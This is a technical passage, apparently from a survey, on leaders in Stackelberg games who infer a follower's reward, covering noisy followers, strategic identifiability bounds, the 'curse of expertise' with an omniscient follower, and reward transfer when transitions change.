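When the room is worth twice the smaller reward, closing the smaller reward is better if βy exceeds ln(1 + √2), or about 0.88. Halving both rewards while β stays at 1 therefore makes it better to leave the smaller reward open. The pair then earns 0.81 with it open and 0.73 with it closed. The halved reward is a positive affine transformation of the original, so knowing Aff(r*) is not enough for this leader, which must also know how large the rewards are relative to the follower's noise.

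The leader's best commitment depends only on the product of β and the reward, as do a softmax follower's choices. A leader that infers both from the same behaviour can therefore get the reward's scale wrong without harm, as long as its estimate of β is wrong by the inverse factor. It may choose badly if it infers the reward from the follower's behaviour but takes β from another source.

A dominating commitment may also fail to exist for an ε-greedy follower, here because the follower plans as if it will make no mistakes. Suppose the room is worth 1 and the corridor leads to a machine with two buttons, where the right one earns 2 and the wrong one loses 20. A follower who picks a random button 10% of the time presses the wrong one 5% of the time, so the machine is worth 0.9 on average, but the follower expects 2 and heads for the corridor. From the start, the pair earns an average of 0.905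 if the leader leaves the machine unlocked and 0.95 if it locks it, although a pair already in the corridor would do better with it unlocked.

Kleine Büning and colleagues propose planning methods that work backwards, computing two values for each state. The first is what the follower expects to earn if it makes no further mistakes, which determines its choices. The second is what the pair will earn on average given the follower's mistakes, which the leader maximises. The methods assume that a dominating commitment exists, so they can miss the best policy. In the game with the room and the corridor, the method for softmax followers leaves the smaller reward open and earns 1.73 instead of 1.76.

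In Maze-Maker and in randomly generated games, these methods nevertheless did better than committing to the leader's half of an optimal joint policy. With softmax followers, the advantage was largest when the follower was noisiest and had almost disappeared at β = 20. With ε-greedy followers, the methods did better at every positive level of randomness tested. The leader knew the true reward in these experiments, so they show how much a leader can lose just by ignoring the follower's mistakes.

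### Predicting the follower instead of recovering its reward

A leader who knows its own reward needs to know the follower's reward only to predict how the follower will respond. Bergerault and colleagues define success this way in the repeated one-shot games described earlier, where the follower has its own reward and is entropy-regularised. They judge an inferred reward by how much the leader loses when it plays the policy that would be best if that reward were correct. They call this aim *strategic identifiability*, as opposed to recovering the reward exactly.

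Their bound on this loss shows that, to keep it small, the leader needs to predict the follower accurately at only two of its own policies, the truly best one and the one it chooses. Let R be the largest absolute reward the leader can receive, and let the prediction error at a policy be the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of the follower's actions. The loss is at most 2R times the larger of the two errors. The leader can overrate its chosen policy by at most R times the error there, and underrate the best policy by at most R times the error there. Since it rated its choice at least as high as the best policy, the loss cannot exceed the sum of these two amounts.

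This argument fails when the leader doesn't know the shared reward. A leader who confuses the one-round games R and R′ from the section on action-dependent rewards predicts the follower perfectly but can still lose 5 in every round.

Even a leader who knows its own reward can learn too little from a single policy, as the section on noisy followers explained. The proof uses two games that look the same at that policy. The leader and follower each have two actions, and the leader earns 1 whenever the follower plays its first action. While learning, the leader plays its own first action with probability 1/2. When the leader plays that action with probability q, the follower gains q − 1/2 in one game and 1/2 − q in the other by playing its first action instead of its second.

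At q = 1/2 the follower is indifferent in both games and plays each action half the time, so the leader cannot tell the games apart, however many rounds it observes. But the leader should choose q = 1 in one game and q = 0 in the other. With an inverse temperature of 1, the right choice earns 0.62 per round and the wrong one 0.38. Whatever q the leader chooses, its losses in the two games add up to more than 0.23, so it cannot do close to the best in both. The proof constructs such a pair of games for every learning policy. A leader who tried q = 1 for a while would see the follower favour a different action in each game.

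Choosing policies freely removes this obstacle but not the need for data. For a follower whose reward has d ≥ 32 unknown weights, Bergerault and colleagues prove that there are games in which every method loses at least

R√(d/K)/44

on average after K ≥ 4d interactions, for some value of the weights. In their hard case, one of the leader's d actions makes the follower slightly more likely to do what the leader wants, and the rest have no effect. Each interaction can test only a few of the actions thoroughly, so some action remains poorly tested. With 32 actions and 3,200 interactions, the right action makes the follower cooperate 51.2% of the time instead of 50%, and the lower bound on the loss is about 0.2% of R.

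Their algorithm starts with a warm-up phase in which the leader plays a mix of policies that together can reveal every weight that affects the follower's behaviour. After that, the leader updates its estimate of the weights after every follower action and commits to the policy for which the follower's response should add the most new information.

A policy is informative when the follower's likely actions differ in the features on which its reward depends. After K adaptive interactions, the leader's loss is at most of order d/√K with high probability. The lower bound has the same dependence on K but grows only with √d. Bergerault and colleagues also state a bound on the expected loss that grows with √d, but it does not follow from the high-probability bound, which grows with d.

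The guarantee also requires a long warm-up, whose length grows exponentially with the follower's inverse temperature η, as do the error bounds of the methods it improves on. In the main experiment, a warm-up of 50 interactions made little difference, so the theoretically required warm-up is probably far longer than necessary.

That experiment models anti-poaching patrols in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon. The leader spreads its patrols over 23 schedules, and a poacher then chooses one of 23 places on a 5 × 5 grid. The poacher's reward depends on the value of the place and how well the patrols cover it. In the true reward, full coverage removes two-thirds of a place's value. The leader knows these features but not their weights.

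Bergerault and colleagues compared their algorithm with two leaders who chose policies at random and three methods that learned from observations of an expert equilibrium. Averaged over 50 runs, it did about as well as or better than all of them on the objective used in training. They then gave the leader ten new objectives, such as protecting particular places, without further observations. The algorithm clearly outperformed the methods that learned from an expert, whose data came only from behaviour around one equilibrium. The results appear only as graphs, and the simulated poacher followed the assumed noise model exactly.

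A second experiment shows that the leader can choose well with a rough estimate. The leader has m actions, and only the first affects the follower, who has two actions and one unknown weight ω. The leader's first action earns it 1 if the follower plays its second action, while any other leader action always earns 0.75. With the true values ω = 1 and η = 2, the follower plays its second action 88% of the time, so the leader's first action is best. To choose it, the leader only needs to learn that ω is above about 0.55, the point where the first action becomes worth more than 0.75. The active algorithm learned this quickly. Leaders who picked policies at random spent most of their interactions on actions that gave no information about ω, and their disadvantage grew with m.

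### A follower who hides the leader's mistakes

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower*, also study a shared reward that only the follower knows. Their setting has no states. In each round the leader picks an action, the follower sees it and best-responds, and the leader observes the response and, unlike Kleine Büning and colleagues' leader, a noisy reward. The leader aims to keep its total regret over T rounds small, whether or not it identifies the reward.

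Seeing the reward does not make this easy. In Zhao and colleagues' hard case, the leader chooses a direction a, and the best choice is an unknown direction θ. The follower can leave the leader's choice in force, which earns the dot product θ · a, override it for a fixed reward slightly below 1, or do something in between. If the fixed reward is 0.9, the follower overrides every direction more than about 26° from θ. The pair then earns 0.9 whichever of those directions the leader chose, so the leader learns only that its choice was more than about 26° from θ.

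In two dimensions, the follower accepts about 14% of directions because they are close enough. In ten dimensions it accepts less than 0.01%, so a leader who searches at random can expect to wait more than 10,000 rounds before it sees any variation in the reward. Zhao and colleagues compare this with a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively while the drivers around it brake. Nothing goes wrong, so the car has no evidence that its manoeuvre was poor.

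They call the problem the curse of expertise. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d ≥ 4 features, they prove that in the worst case the leader's regret grows at least in proportion to T^((d−4)/(d−2)), which is T^0.9 for d = 22. (An informal version of the theorem in their introduction has d − 3 in place of d − 4.) If the leader could choose the follower's action too, its regret would grow only as d√T, because it could see what its own choices earn without the follower overriding them. A method that ignores the follower's responses achieves regret of order T^((d+1)/(d+2)) for any reward of this form.

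The leader here earns at least 0.9 without learning anything, but to earn 0.99 it must find θ to within about 8°. Finding θ would be easier if the follower made mistakes. If the follower chose between accepting and overriding with a softmax response, the log-ratio of the two probabilities would be proportional to θ · a − 0.9 for every direction a the leader tried. If the leader knew the softmax parameter β and could estimate the probabilities accurately, ten suitable directions would determine θ in ten dimensions.

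In other games, a follower who always best-responds makes learning much faster. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a robot drops goods somewhere and a human carries them to where they should go. The robot can see where the human takes them and deliver them there next time. They state that in a game of this kind, the leader's regret grows only as log²T if it observes the responses, and as √T if it sees only rewards. In another game, where the leader can learn from the follower but not copy it, observing the responses reduces the regret from at least T^((d−4)/(d−2)) to √T. The curse therefore depends on whether the follower's response shows the leader what it should have done or only compensates for what it did.

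### When the transitions change

An inferred reward that produces good play in one environment may partly reflect features of that environment. Kleine Büning and colleagues illustrate this with a follower who walks to the same corner in three different mazes. They inferred the reward separately from the follower's behaviour in each maze, with full knowledge of its policy, and got three different estimates of which squares were valuable. They describe this as overfitting to the environment's dynamics.

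A reward that ranks all the states correctly can still fail in a new environment. Suppose the leader in the three-state game believes the rewards are (0, 2, 3) and must choose, from state 1, between two options that the follower cannot refuse. The first takes the pair to state 2 permanently. The second takes it to state 3 or back to state 1, with probability 1/2 each, and keeps it there. Under r*, state 2 earns 1 per step and the gamble earns 1.5 on average. The leader expects 2 per step from state 2 and chooses it, which lowers the pair's expected return by 4.5. To avoid such losses under all transitions, the leader has to know the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order. By the converse result derived from Theorem 2, this means knowing r* up to a positive affine transformation.

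Approximate knowledge of the reward is still useful, because the bound of 20ε for γ = 0.9 holds for any transitions. After ten episodes of bisection, the midpoint of the remaining interval is within 0.0005 of the true reward of state 2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A leader who plans with this estimate loses at most 0.01 in any game with the same three states and discount factor, provided the follower is optimal.

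If the reward may depend on actions, the leader may have learned a shaped reward, which is correct only for the old transitions. How much this costs depends on how far the transitions move. Let δ be the largest total change, over all states and pairs of actions, in the probabilities of the next state. Applying shaping with a function h under the old transitions instead of the new ones changes each reward by at most

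γδ(max h − min h)/2.

For the earlier shaped reward, with h = (0, 0, −3) and γ = 0.9, this is 1.35δ, so the leader's plan loses at most 27δ. If the only change is that the route misses its destination 1% of the time, δ is 0.02 and the loss is at most 0.54. When two of the leader's actions swapped their effects, δ was 2, and the pair lost 15.

Learning from two environments can protect the leader against larger changes. A reward inferred from limited data fits each environment only approximately, so its error lies near each environment's set of undetectable reward changes, but not necessarily near where the two sets meet. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2024 paper on transferability uses the angles between these sets to explain when learning from two environments works for entropy-regularised experts.

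The simplest case is two lines that cross at an angle α. A point within a distance e of both lines can be as far as e/sin(α/2) from the crossing. This distance is 1.4e if the lines are perpendicular and 11.5e if they cross at 10°. In the reward problem, the crossing corresponds to the added constants, which are harmless. Two nearly alike environments may therefore identify the reward in theory, but a leader with limited data may still be badly wrong in a third environment.
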